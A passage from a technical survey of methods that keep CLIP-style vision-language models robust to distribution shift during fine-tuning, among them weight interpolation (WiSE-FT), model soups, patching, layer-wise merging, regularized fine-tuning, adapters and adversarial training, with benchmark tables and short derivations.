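1. Save the zero-shot weights θ₀, including the classifier that the text encoder builds from the class names.
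2. Fine-tune a copy on the task's labelled data in the usual way, which gives the weights θ₁.
3. Choose a mixing coefficient α between 0 and 1 and build a model with the weights (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

The average applies to each weight separately. If a weight is 0.20 before fine-tuning and 0.26 after it, α = 0.5 gives 0.23. In pseudocode:

```
theta0 = weights of the zero-shot model
theta1 = fine_tune(copy of theta0, task_data)

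for alpha in [0.0, 0.1, ..., 1.0]:
    for each parameter p:
        theta[p] = (1 - alpha) * theta0[p] + alpha * theta1[p]
    evaluate(theta)
```

Trying another α requires a new evaluation but no new training. Averaging produces a single network of the original size, so it runs as fast as either of the two models.

### Results on ImageNet

The table shows results for CLIP's ViT-L/14 with 336-pixel images, fine-tuned end to end.

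| α | ImageNet | Average of the five shifted sets | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 76.6% | 73.4% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 60.9% | 69.1% | 77.7% |
| 0.2 | 83.2% | 76.7% | 76.5% | 90.3% | 64.3% | 71.6% | 80.8% |
| 0.35 | 85.7% | 77.4% | 78.7% | 90.1% | 65.0% | 72.0% | 81.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% | 79.5% | 89.4% | 64.7% | 71.1% | 79.9% |
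| 0.65 | 87.1% | 75.5% | 79.3% | 87.8% | 63.6% | 69.6% | 77.4% |
| 0.8 | 86.9% | 73.3% | 78.4% | 85.1% | 61.7% | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2% | 68.6% | 76.8% | 79.8% | 57.9% | 63.3% | 65.4% |

At α = 0.5, the averaged model is more accurate than both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models on all six test sets. Even a small move from the fine-tuned weights toward the zero-shot weights, to α = 0.8, raises average shifted accuracy by 4.7 points and slightly improves ImageNet accuracy.

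Averaging the weights recovers only part of the zero-shot model's effective robustness (ρ). At α = 0.5, the averaged model has 86.8% accuracy on ImageNet, for which the baseline trend predicts 77.7% on ImageNetV2. Its actual ImageNetV2 accuracy is 1.8 points above that prediction, compared with a ρ of +5.8 points for the zero-shot model and −0.1 for the fine-tuned model. The averaged model still has the highest ImageNetV2 accuracy of the three because it combines some of the zero-shot model's robustness with the accuracy gained in fine-tuning.

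Averaging also helps a linear probe. At α = 0.5, ImageNet accuracy falls from 85.2% to 83.7%, but average shifted accuracy rises from 72.6% to 75.9%. At α = 0.8, the averaged model scores 85.3% and 74.8%, better than the original probe on both.

WiSE-FT can also improve accuracy on the task used for fine-tuning. On seven datasets, including ImageNet, WiSE-FT with α = 0.5 raised accuracy on the task's test set by 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 98.6% to 99.3%, halving the error rate.

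### Other shifts and other models

Wortsman and colleagues also tested six shifts outside the main ImageNet group. They trained only the last layer for the two video sets and the whole network for the others. The iWildCam scores are macro F1, and the FMoW scores are accuracy in the worst region.

| Shifted set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | α = 0.5 | Gain over fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
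| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.5% | 95.9% | 97.6% | +1.7 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 88.8% | 91.3% | 93.4% | +2.1 |
| FMoW | 23.8% | 46.0% | 49.5% | +3.5 |
| iWildCam | 15.5% | 39.9% | 46.1% | +6.2 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 95.9% | 86.5% | 95.5% | +9.0 |
| YTBB-Robust | 95.8% | 66.5% | 89.7% | +23.2 |

Reference performance fell by at most 0.3 points. The two largest gains are on the video sets, where fine-tuning had done the most damage, but the averaged model still performs worse there than the zero-shot one. Someone who expected only images like those in YTBB-Robust would do better not to fine-tune at all. The results on FMoW and iWildCam are more surprising, because averaging with the zero-shot model helps even though that model is poor at both tasks.

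The method also works for ALIGN, two sizes of BASIC, and a vision transformer trained on JFT's class labels instead of captions. Each cell below gives ImageNet accuracy, followed by average accuracy on the five shifted datasets.

| Model | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.3% / 58.1% | 81.3% / 53.8% | 81.7% / 63.0% |
| ALIGN | 76.4% / 74.6% | 88.2% / 75.0% | 86.3% / 78.4% |
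| JFT ViT-H/14 | 72.9% / 65.3% | 85.4% / 69.8% | 82.9% / 72.1% |
| BASIC-M | 81.4% / 74.5% | 86.2% / 73.2% | 85.6% / 77.3% |
| BASIC-L | 85.6% / 84.1% | 87.5% / 76.3% | 87.9% / 83.4% |

At α = 0.5, every model is more accurate on the shifted datasets than its fine-tuned version, but ALIGN loses 1.9 points on ImageNet and the JFT model loses 2.5. BASIC-L improves on ImageNet, but its average accuracy on the shifted datasets stays below that of the zero-shot model.

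### Why it works for a linear head

When fine-tuning changes only the last layer, both models share the same features g(x), and averaging the weights is exactly the same as averaging the scores:

g(x)ᵀ[(1 − α)W₀ + αW₁] = (1 − α) · g(x)ᵀW₀ + α · g(x)ᵀW₁

For each image, the averaged model uses the prediction of whichever model is more confident, after weighting by α. This helps if each model tends to be confident when it is right.

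In an invented task with two classes, cat and dog, a model's margin is its score for cat minus its score for dog, so a negative margin on a picture of a cat is a mistake. On a photograph of a cat, the zero-shot model has a margin of −0.5 and the fine-tuned model has +3. On a sketch of a cat, the zero-shot model has +2 and the fine-tuned model has −1. With α = 0.5, the margins are +1.25 and +0.5, so both answers are correct although each original model got one wrong. The same is true for any α between about 0.14 and 0.67. Below that range, the averaged model repeats the zero-shot model's mistake on the photograph, and above it, the fine-tuned model's mistake on the sketch.

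The useful range of α depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling the fine-tuned model's scores would shift the range to about 0.08 to 0.5 without changing either model's own predictions. The same α can therefore have different effects for different models. For ALIGN, Wortsman and colleagues rescaled the zero-shot classifier using ImageNet's training set before averaging.

They checked whether CLIP behaves like the example. The zero-shot model's mistakes differed from the probe's more than the mistakes of two probes trained on different halves of ImageNet differed from each other. The probe had a larger gap between its highest and second-highest scores on ImageNet, while the zero-shot model had a larger gap on shifted data. When the two disagreed, the averaged model's prediction matched the zero-shot model's more often on every shifted set except ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet.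 For linear heads, an exact identity and these measurements support the explanation.

### Why it can work for a whole network

A deep network's output is not linear in its weights, so there is no general reason to expect an average of two networks to work. If the two start from different random weights, the average is usually no better than guessing. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network has two hidden units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. In network A, unit 1 reads x₁ and has output weight +1, while unit 2 reads x₂ and has output weight −1. Network B has the same units in the opposite order. Both networks compute

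max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂)

In the averaged network, each unit receives (x₁ + x₂)/2, and each output weight is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. The averaged network therefore outputs 0 for every input, although the two original networks computed the same function. Fine-tuning starts from an existing arrangement of units and changes the weights only slightly, so unit 1 usually keeps roughly the same function.

Two sets of weights have linear mode connectivity if error stays low all along the straight line between them. Earlier researchers observed it between networks that share part of their training, and between two fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network. WiSE-FT uses the line between the pretrained model and its fine-tuned copy, which only makes sense if the pretrained model can already do the task.

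Accuracy along the line should at least beat the result of choosing one of the two models at random for each image, with probability α for the fine-tuned one:

accuracy((1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁) ≥ (1 − α) · accuracy(θ₀) + α · accuracy(θ₁)

Wortsman and colleagues found that the averaged model was at least as accurate as a random choice between the zero-shot and fine-tuned models, weighted by α, for every α they tried on ImageNet and the five shifted sets. At α = 0.5, the averaged model scores 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the shifted sets, while random choice would give 81.4% and 71.0%.

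They also prove that the linear explanation carries over to the whole network in a special case. If the output changes linearly as the weights move from θ₀ to θ₁, then

f(θ₀ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)) = f(θ₀) + α[f(θ₁) − f(θ₀)] = (1 − α)f(θ₀) + αf(θ₁)

and averaging weights again equals averaging scores. Real networks meet this condition only approximately, and the two kinds of average do differ in practice.

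One conjecture from earlier work is that fine-tuned models lie near the edge of a wide region of low error, and that averaging moves them closer to its centre. Plots of error around CLIP's weights appear to show such a region, but each covers only a two-dimensional slice of a space with millions of dimensions. Wortsman and colleagues leave open why error on shifted data should have a similar shape to error on the reference data, and nobody else has explained it.

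### Choosing α

Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. For the two CLIP models they examined most closely, the average over the shifted test sets at this value was within 0.5 points of the best. The gap could be larger on a single test set, reaching 2.4 points on ImageNet-A for the smaller model.

Choosing a better value is difficult because most users have no labelled shifted data, and accuracy on the reference data peaks at a larger α than accuracy on the shifted data. For the large CLIP model, ImageNet accuracy peaks at an α between 0.6 and 0.7, while average shifted accuracy peaks at 0.35. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) follows earlier work in choosing the α with the best reference validation score. For ALIGN, using that rule would mean setting α to 0.9 or more and losing at least 2 points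 of average shifted accuracy.

Accuracy on the reference data changes slowly near its peak, so another option is to use the smallest α that gives close to peak accuracy. The table applies this rule to the published results, allowing accuracy up to half a percentage point below the best on ImageNet.

| Model | α with the best shifted average | Smallest α within the tolerance | ImageNet at that α | Shifted average at that α | Best shifted average |
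|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 86.6% | 77.2% | 77.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 82.1% | 62.6% | 63.5% |
| ALIGN | 0.45–0.55 | 0.75 | 87.9% | 77.5% | 78.4% |
| JFT ViT-H/14 | 0.60–0.70 | 0.75 | 84.9% | 72.3% | 72.5% |
| BASIC-M | 0.45 | 0.55 | 85.8% | 77.1% | 77.4% |
| BASIC-L | 0.10–0.20 | 0.20 | 87.5% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

The rule loses at most 0.9 points of shifted accuracy here, while α = 0.5 loses 1.6 for BASIC-L. However, these are all ImageNet models tested on the same shifts, and a half-point tolerance could be a poor choice elsewhere, such as with a small validation set, where noise alone can exceed half a point.

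The best value of α also depends on the amount of labelled data. When Wortsman and colleagues trained last layers on one image per class, small values worked best, because the fine-tuned classifier was worse than the zero-shot one. Larger values worked better as the number of images grew.

Published scores can be optimistic because researchers often choose α on the test data. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026), which adapts an image-text model to fashion search, compares ten values of α on the evaluation benchmarks and calls this standard practice. It argues that the risk of overfitting is minimal because only one number is chosen. That is reasonable for random noise, but the chosen α also reflects knowledge of the shift that a user would not have. Wortsman and colleagues also report results for an "optimal" α, chosen separately for each column of their table. No single α reaches both the 87.1%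 on ImageNet and the 77.4% on the shifted sets listed in that row.

*Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model's internal representations with those of the pretrained model, using only unlabelled images from the target task. Of the signals tested, this similarity was the best at ranking fine-tuned models by how much zero-shot accuracy they had kept. Users could use it to detect when fine-tuning has gone too far, but keeping zero-shot accuracy on other tasks doesn't guarantee accuracy on a shifted version of the target task.

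Averaging also makes the fine-tuning settings less important. Fine-tuning with a high learning rate had greatly reduced CLIP's accuracy under distribution shift, and WiSE-FT recovered the lost accuracy. In tests by Wortsman and colleagues, no change to the learning rate, training length or regularization beat varying α alone.

### Averaging scores

A score ensemble keeps both models and averages their outputs, so each image takes two passes through a network instead of one. Wortsman and colleagues found that score ensembling and weight averaging gave zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP a similar trade-off between accuracy on the reference distribution and accuracy under shift. Averaging weights is therefore usually the better choice when it is possible.

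A score ensemble can also combine networks of different designs, whose weights cannot be averaged. EfficientNet-B6 (NoisyStudent) reaches 86.5% accuracy on ImageNet and averages 62.3% on the five shifted sets. Mixing its scores equally with those of zero-shot CLIP gives 86.2% and 75.9%. With the larger EfficientNet-L2, an equal mixture gives 87.4% and 78.8%, a higher shifted average than WiSE-FT reached with CLIP at any α. Zero-shot CLIP can therefore help a model trained separately from it, so linear mode connectivity cannot be the only source of the benefit.

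### Moving averages of the weights

Some training programs already keep an average of the weights as training proceeds. An exponential moving average μ starts at μ₀ = θ₀, and after each step t it becomes

μₜ = βμₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)θₜ

where θₜ are the current weights and β is slightly below 1. After T steps, the starting weights still make up a share βᵀ of the average. This makes it equivalent to WiSE-FT with α = 1 − βᵀ, except that the second model is an average over the training run instead of its endpoint. For 10,000 steps and β = 0.9999, βᵀ is about 0.37, so α is about 0.63.

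Varying β moved CLIP along nearly the same curve as varying α, while early stopping and lower learning rates gave results below that curve. β must be set before training, but α can be chosen afterwards. Applying WiSE-FT to a moving average sometimes improved robustness further.

### Averaged models under the two-test measure

The apparent robustness of zero-shot CLIP models mostly disappeared when Shi and colleagues measured it using reference tests for both ImageNet and the pretraining data. They also applied this measure to models they had pretrained on LAION or YFCC and fine-tuned on ImageNet. The weight-averaged LAION models kept an average effective robustness of 4.68 points, compared with 2.01 after plain fine-tuning. Most of it came from ImageNet-Sketch (10.21 points) and ImageNet-R (7.40), while the figure for ObjectNet was only 0.31. The corresponding average for YFCC models was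 1.63 points.

This could mean that averaging adds robustness beyond what the training data explain. Shi and colleagues draw no definite conclusion, because their measure requires a reference test for each model's training distribution. The averaged weights did not come directly from training on any data, so it is unclear which distribution to use. Plain fine-tuning also leaves the LAION models 7.50 points above the prediction on ImageNet-Sketch, so the prediction may simply fit models trained in two stages less well.

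### Model soups

People who fine-tune a model usually try many settings, keep the best model and throw away the rest. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) average the weights of these fine-tuned models instead. Unlike WiSE-FT, this method doesn't require a pretrained model that can already do the task.

A uniform soup averages all the models. Some settings give bad models, which can spoil the average, so the main method is a greedy soup:

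1. Sort the models by accuracy on held-out reference data.
2. Start with the best one.
3. Add the next model to the average, and keep it there only if held-out accuracy does not fall.
4. Repeat until every model has had a turn.

The team fine-tuned 72 copies of CLIP's ViT-B/32 on ImageNet with random settings and held out about 2% of the training images to choose among the copies.

| Method | ImageNet | Average of the five shifted sets |
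|---|---|---|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Second-best single model | 79.89% | 43.87% |
| Uniform soup of all the models | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Soup with learned weights for each layer | 81.37% | 50.87% |
| Score ensemble of all models | 81.19% | 50.77% |
| Greedy score ensemble | 81.90% | 49.44% |

The two best single models differ by half a point on ImageNet but by 4 points under shift, so choosing one by its reference accuracy leaves accuracy under shift partly to chance. Soups avoid this choice by averaging the models' weights. The greedy soup is more accurate than the uniform soup on ImageNet but slightly less accurate under shift, probably because greedy selection uses only reference data. The greedy score ensemble shows the same pattern more strongly, and it has to run every model it keeps.

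The gain shrinks when the best single model is already very good. For a much larger vision transformer pretrained on three billion JFT images, the greedy soup raised ImageNet accuracy from 90.78% to 90.94% and accuracy under distribution shift from 84.68% to 85.02%. Soups also work badly with high learning rates, which can move models into separate regions of low error. For pairs of models trained this way, averaging their scores worked better than averaging their weights.

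### Patching a model for new tasks

Interpolation can also improve a model on tasks it does badly without harming its other abilities. In *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) fine-tune CLIP on such a task and then average the original and fine-tuned weights. They keep the text-built head frozen during fine-tuning so that the model can still classify anything a user describes. They choose α using held-out labelled data from both the new task and a task that should not get worse, usually ImageNet. Choosing α is harder under distribution shift, where the second kind of data is missing.

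They patched ViT-L/14 separately for nine tasks, including MNIST, reading house numbers and estimating the distance to the nearest car. Accuracy on the new tasks rose by 15 to 60 points, while ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one point. The best α hardly changed when they chose to protect accuracy on another task instead of ImageNet.

Patching worked better on larger models. Fine-tuning changes their weights and internal representations proportionally less, so the zero-shot and fine-tuned models are more alike. Patching worked less well on ResNets than on vision transformers of similar size.

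Interpolation can patch a single model for several tasks. Fine-tuning ViT-L/14 on all nine tasks together and then interpolating gave a combined accuracy (the average of the new and the protected tasks) only half a point below that of nine separate models. Adding tasks one after another is harder because the accuracy losses accumulate. For the small ViT-B/32, adding tasks this way without interpolation left combined accuracy 4.6 points below the original model's, while interpolating after every task left it 11 points above. Fine-tuning a separate model for each task and averaging their weights gave the weakest results.

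Patching sometimes helps with classes it didn't cover. Ilharco and colleagues split a satellite image dataset into two halves with different classes, and patching on the first half raised accuracy on the second by 7.3 points. They also fine-tuned CLIP on images with artificially added misleading words, which raised accuracy on real photographs with misleading labels by 41 points. This suggests that patching could reduce CLIP's tendency to classify an image by the words in it.

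### Mixing layer by layer

WiSE-FT uses one α for the whole network, although some layers may need more of the fine-tuned weights than others. Model Stock, a 2024 method, sets a separate coefficient for each layer by comparing two fine-tuned models. If φ is the angle between the changes that fine-tuning made to a layer in the two models, the method averages these changes and multiplies the result by

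λ = 2 cos φ / (1 + cos φ)

When cos φ falls from 0.6 to 0.2, λ falls from 0.75 to 0.33, and the layer stays closer to its pretrained weights. The idea is that changes two training runs agree on are more likely to be useful. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) builds on this use of the pretrained model as an anchor.

In *Model soups need only one ingredient*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026) applied Model Stock to all 2,415 pairs of 70 models from the soup experiments. Many merged models were worse than the better of their two original models on both ImageNet and the shifted sets. Pairs whose weights had changed in similar directions did best.

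This seems to contradict *Model soups*, which found that averaging helped more when the angle between the changes was wider. But *Model soups* compared the merged model with the average accuracy of its parents, which is easier to beat than the accuracy of the better parent. The merging rules also differ, since Model Stock moves back towards the pretrained weights when two models' changes point in different directions and a soup does not. Neither finding shows that the angle alone determines whether a merge will work.

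Most users have only one fine-tuned model, so Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues propose MonoSoup, which works layer by layer and needs neither a second model nor any data.

1. Subtract the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned ones to get the change D.
2. Use singular value decomposition to write D as a sum of simple patterns with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …
3. Put the k strongest patterns in one part, S, and the rest in another, R. A formula based on how evenly the strengths are spread sets k.
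4. Calculate r = (σₖ₊₁/σ₁)² and c = ‖R‖/‖D‖, which are large when the weaker patterns matter more.
5. Set λ = r + (1 − r)c and replace D by (1 − λ)S + λR.

On ImageNet, deleting the weaker patterns lowered both reference and shifted accuracy, so MonoSoup keeps them. If λ is 0.5, the stronger and weaker patterns both shrink by half, and the result for that layer is exactly WiSE-FT with α = 0.5. λ can be close to this value. For example, it is 0.48 when r = 0.05 and c = 0.45. Part of MonoSoup's benefit may therefore come from moving the weights back towards the pretrained model, as WiSE-FT does.

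MonoSoup raised the shifted accuracy of all 70 models, and it helped poor models most. Shifted accuracy rose from 36.7% to 42.8% for the model where it was lowest, but only from 48.0% to 48.9% for the model with the highest ImageNet accuracy. Applying WiSE-FT afterwards gave a better trade-off than WiSE-FT alone, so treating the two parts differently does seem to help. On versions of the small language model Qwen3-0.6B fine-tuned for mathematics and multiple-choice questions, MonoSoup raised scores by 0.7 to 1.9 points on every benchmark.

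*RoFt-Mol* (2025), a study of models for molecules, instead learns a separate α for each layer by gradient descent on the validation loss. This is more flexible, but if the validation data come from the reference distribution, it favours the fine-tuned weights, just as choosing a single α on those data does.

### Where interpolation helps less

Simple interpolation still works on newer models. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* tests it on a DFN model fine-tuned on photographs of birds. Averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights equally (α = 0.5) raised accuracy from 71.6% to 82.3% on bird species outside the training set, and from 91.1% to 91.5% on species in it.

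*Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) reports less favorable results. Setting α = 0.5 improved every method it tested on DomainNet but made them worse on iWildCam, where zero-shot CLIP is weak. A weak zero-shot model doesn't necessarily make averaging harmful, though, since Wortsman and colleagues gained 6.2 points on iWildCam with the same α and a zero-shot score of only 15.5%. Their hand-written captions for iWildCam may have given them a more useful starting point. Values of α closer to 1 might have reduced the harm in the newer study.

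Interpolation also failed to help a Turkish speech recognition model in *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026). On recordings from the same sources as the training data, errors rose steadily as the weights moved back towards the original model. On an independent test set, the averaged model got 8.71% of words wrong, between the 7.95% and 9.18% of the two models it came from, whereas in image classification the average often beats both. *Speech-FT* (2025) found that interpolation alone may not be enough for speech models, which first needed a more stable form of fine-tuning.

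Interpolation also recovers less lost performance when training has already kept the model close to its starting point. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* describes a training method designed to preserve CLIP's embeddings, and adding interpolation raised average accuracy under distribution shift only from 63.2% to 63.5%. In *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026), a study of video search, training once with a penalty for losing old abilities gave about the same result as training without the penalty and then interpolating, and it didn't require choosing α.

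## Fine-tuning that stays close to the pretrained model

Weight interpolation restores robustness after fine-tuning, whereas other methods change the training itself so that the model loses less of it. These methods keep either the weights, the training loss, the outputs or the embeddings close to the pretrained model's while the rest adapts to the task. Some instead freeze the whole network and train only small added layers.

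### Penalties on the distance between weights

The most direct method adds a penalty on the distance between the current weights θ and the zero-shot weights θ₀:

L(θ) = classification loss(θ) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Ordinary weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, whereas this penalty, L2-SP, pulls it towards its pretrained value.

A simple case shows how the penalty relates to interpolation. Suppose the classification loss for one weight is ½h(θ − θ₁)², where θ₁ is the value that plain fine-tuning would reach and h measures how steeply the loss rises around it. Setting the derivative of the total loss to zero gives

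θ = θ₀ + [h / (h + 2λ)] · (θ₁ − θ₀)

This is an interpolated weight with a mixing coefficient of h/(h + 2λ). If λ = 1, a weight with h = 8 moves 80% of the way to its fine-tuned value, and a weight with h = 0.5 moves 20%. The penalty gives each weight its own coefficient and keeps weights that matter little for the task closer to their pretrained values. But trying another λ requires retraining, and a real network's loss is not this simple.

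Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tested the penalty on CLIP's ViT-B/16 in *Finetune like you pretrain*. Plain fine-tuning on ImageNet gave 81.4% reference accuracy and an average of 54.8% on the five shifted sets. The penalty raised these to 81.6% and 57.9%. Interpolating between the pretrained weights and the plain fine-tuned weights helped much more, giving 82.5% and 61.3%. On iWildCam and FMoW, the penalty changed every score by half a point or less. Goyal and colleagues chose settings by reference accuracy, which may have favoured a weak penalty.

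Two newer methods, TPGM and SPD, also restrict how far the weights can move. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) compared them with WiSE-FT on the same CLIP model. Across ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, TPGM averaged 65.5%, SPD 64.9% and WiSE-FT 66.6%. Zsolt Kira co-wrote this paper and the papers that introduced TPGM and SPD, so the comparison is unlikely to be biased against those two methods.

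### Keeping the contrastive loss

Goyal and colleagues' own method, FLYP, continues CLIP's pretraining on the task's images.

1. Draw a batch of labelled images.
2. For each image, write a caption for its class, such as "a photo of a lemon", using a randomly chosen template.
3. Update the image encoder and the text encoder on these pairs, using the contrastive loss from CLIP's pretraining.
4. After training, build the classifier from class captions, as for a zero-shot model.

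Ordinary fine-tuning compares each image with all the classes and updates only the image encoder and the last layer. FLYP compares each image with the captions in its batch and has no separate last layer.

When a batch contains several images of the same class, the loss treats each image's caption as wrong for the others, even though it names their class. In PatchCamelyon, a tumour-detection task with two classes, this affects about half the captions in a batch. But when Goyal and colleagues removed the terms that did this from the loss, accuracy fell by 1.3 points.

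A short calculation suggests why the repeated captions do little harm. PatchCamelyon has only one template, so all captions for a class are identical and have the same similarity s to an image. If there are m of them and the remaining captions contribute R to the sum over the batch, the image's term in the contrastive loss (leaving out the scale factor) is

−log [ eˢ / (m·eˢ + R) ] = log m − log [ m·eˢ / (m·eˢ + R) ]

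The first part is a constant, and the second still rewards a higher score for the correct class. This doesn't explain why removing the terms lowered accuracy, and Goyal and colleagues leave open why FLYP works so well.

In the FLYP experiments, both the loss and the text encoder mattered. On iWildCam, training both encoders with the ordinary classification loss lowered reference performance by 2 points and performance under shift by 0.6. Keeping the contrastive loss but freezing the text encoder lowered them by 2.5 and 1.3 points, respectively. The differences under shift are uncertain because the 95% interval for FLYP's shifted score was ±1.2 points.

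On ImageNet, FLYP reached 82.6% reference accuracy and averaged 60.2% under shift. Training the head first gave 81.8% and 60.5%, so FLYP improved on that method only in reference accuracy.

### Matching the zero-shot model's outputs

Fine-tuning on class labels can make CLIP worse at recognising an image's style. In *Context-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022) had CLIP sort images into art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches by comparing them with captions. Fine-tuning reduced its accuracy from 82.5% to 26.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The image encoder may still distinguish the styles, because the test shows only that its embeddings no longer match the captions. Onda and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a model fine-tuned on birds.

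Mao and colleagues' method, CAR-FT, tries to preserve this ability. For each caption template, it averages the text embeddings over all classes, which leaves one vector for "a sketch of", another for "a photo of", and so on. Comparing an image with these vectors gives a probability for each context c. If p₀ holds the probabilities from the frozen zero-shot model and p those from the model in training, the loss is

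L = classification loss + Σ_c p₀(c) · log [ p₀(c) / p(c) ]

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match. Suppose the zero-shot model gives an image probabilities of 0.7 for a photograph, 0.2 for a sketch and 0.1 for a painting. If fine-tuning moves these to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the penalty is 0.17. The model can still change its embeddings to separate the classes better, as long as the context probabilities stay the same.

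CAR-FT raised ImageNet accuracy to 83.3%, compared with 81.2% for ordinary fine-tuning from the text-built head. On the shifted test sets, Mao and colleagues report average accuracies of 56.9% for CAR-FT and 48.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. These averages are not comparable with those in other papers because their zero-shot CLIP scores 29.8% on ObjectNet, while Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models*, report 54.0% for the same architecture. The two papers' zero-shot scores agree on the other four shifted sets, where CAR-FT averages 63.0% and ordinary fine-tuning 54.0%.

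### Moving all embeddings together

DiVE, the method in *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models*, preserves the positions of embeddings relative to one another. It combines FLYP's contrastive loss on the task with a constraint on three million captioned images from Conceptual Captions. For each of these images x and its caption t, it measures how far fine-tuning has moved the embedding:

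u = f(x) − f₀(x) and v = g(t) − g₀(t)

Here f and g are the image and text encoders, and the subscript 0 marks their pretrained versions. If every embedding moves by the same vector, the difference between any two embeddings stays as it was. DiVE therefore minimises

L = contrastive loss + λ · average of ( ‖u − m‖² + ‖v − m‖² + ‖u − v‖² )

where m is a running average of the movements. The first two terms in the brackets keep all the movements alike, and the third keeps each image aligned with its own caption.

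On CLIP's ViT-B/16, DiVE reached 82.5% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 63.2% under distribution shift, without interpolation. On ten other classification tasks, it averaged 63.7%, much closer to the zero-shot model's 66.0% than FLYP's 49.5%.

The researchers compared DiVE with SnD, which uses an ordinary classification or contrastive loss but discourages any movement of image embeddings. SnD averaged 60.7% under shift and 54.4% on the other tasks. The researchers attribute DiVE's advantage to being able to move embeddings together, but they also report that its movements were only about 0.001 to 0.0001 long, for embeddings of length 1. DiVE therefore also barely moved the embeddings of the captioned images. Its constraint also had a weight of 1,000, chosen from five values, while SnD's kept the weight of 1 from earlier work. A stronger constraint improved SnD on the other tasks but severely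 reduced its ImageNet accuracy. Constraining the captions as well as the images may also have helped DiVE.

Because of the extra images, DiVE needed 2.7 times as much memory as FLYP, and each epoch took 59 minutes instead of 36. DiVE still averaged 62.3% under shift with 118,000 captioned images instead of three million.

### Training small added layers

Adapters are small trainable layers inserted into a frozen network. Kim and colleagues' R-Adapter places them after the attention and feed-forward blocks in both of CLIP's encoders. It trains 20.5 million parameters, compared with 86.7 million for ordinary fine-tuning of ViT-B/16's image encoder.

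Each adapter adds XA to its input X, where A is a trainable matrix. If the frozen layer before it has the weight matrix W, the two can merge into a single layer with weights W(A + I), where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying A by α before merging gives

W(αA + I) = (1 − α)W + αW(A + I)

The right-hand side is the same interpolation that WiSE-FT uses, with the merged layer as the fine-tuned layer. R-Adapter uses α = 0.5. During training, it also switches adapters off at random and keeps a moving average of their weights. Its contrastive loss counts every caption of the right class as a match and requires a margin between matching and non-matching pairs.

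Most of the gain comes from interpolation. On ViT-B/32, adapters without these additions averaged 47.7% accuracy under shift, below the zero-shot model's 48.7%. Interpolation alone, which scales the adapters by α, raised this to 53.5%, and the complete method reached 54.3%. Training few parameters therefore did little by itself to preserve accuracy under shift.

### Adding adversarial robustness

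Training on adversarial examples usually lowers CLIP's accuracy on ordinary images. GRACE, a method from Chopra and colleagues, tries to avoid this by combining three techniques, including LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix and learns a small correction made from two narrow matrices. GRACE also searches for small weight changes that raise the loss and trains the model to do well despite them.

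The third technique keeps an image's embedding stable. GRACE calculates one embedding for the original image, one for an adversarial version and one with changed weights. It puts the dot products of the three in a 3 × 3 matrix G and adds a penalty to the other losses:

L = classification loss + λ₁ · loss under changed weights + λ₂ · √|det G|

The last term is the volume of the box that the three vectors span. It is close to zero when all three vectors are closely aligned, but also when only two of them are, so a small penalty does not guarantee a stable embedding.

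The table shows Chopra and colleagues' results for ViT-B/16. In the last row, an attack could change each pixel value by up to 4/255 of its range.

| Test | Zero-shot | Plain fine-tuning | WiSE-FT | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.4% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 82.3% |
| ImageNetV2 | 61.9% | 70.6% | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 77.6% | 65.6% | 75.1% | 67.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.3% | 45.1% | 51.6% | 49.3% |
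| ImageNet-A | 50.1% | 36.6% | 47.6% | 31.2% |
| ImageNet under attack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 32.4% |

GRACE loses much less accuracy on unmodified images than earlier adversarial methods do. PMG-AFT, the most accurate of those methods under attack, scored 33.6% on attacked ImageNet images but only 68.5% on unmodified ones. However, GRACE scores 7 points lower than WiSE-FT on ImageNet-R and 16 points lower on ImageNet-A.

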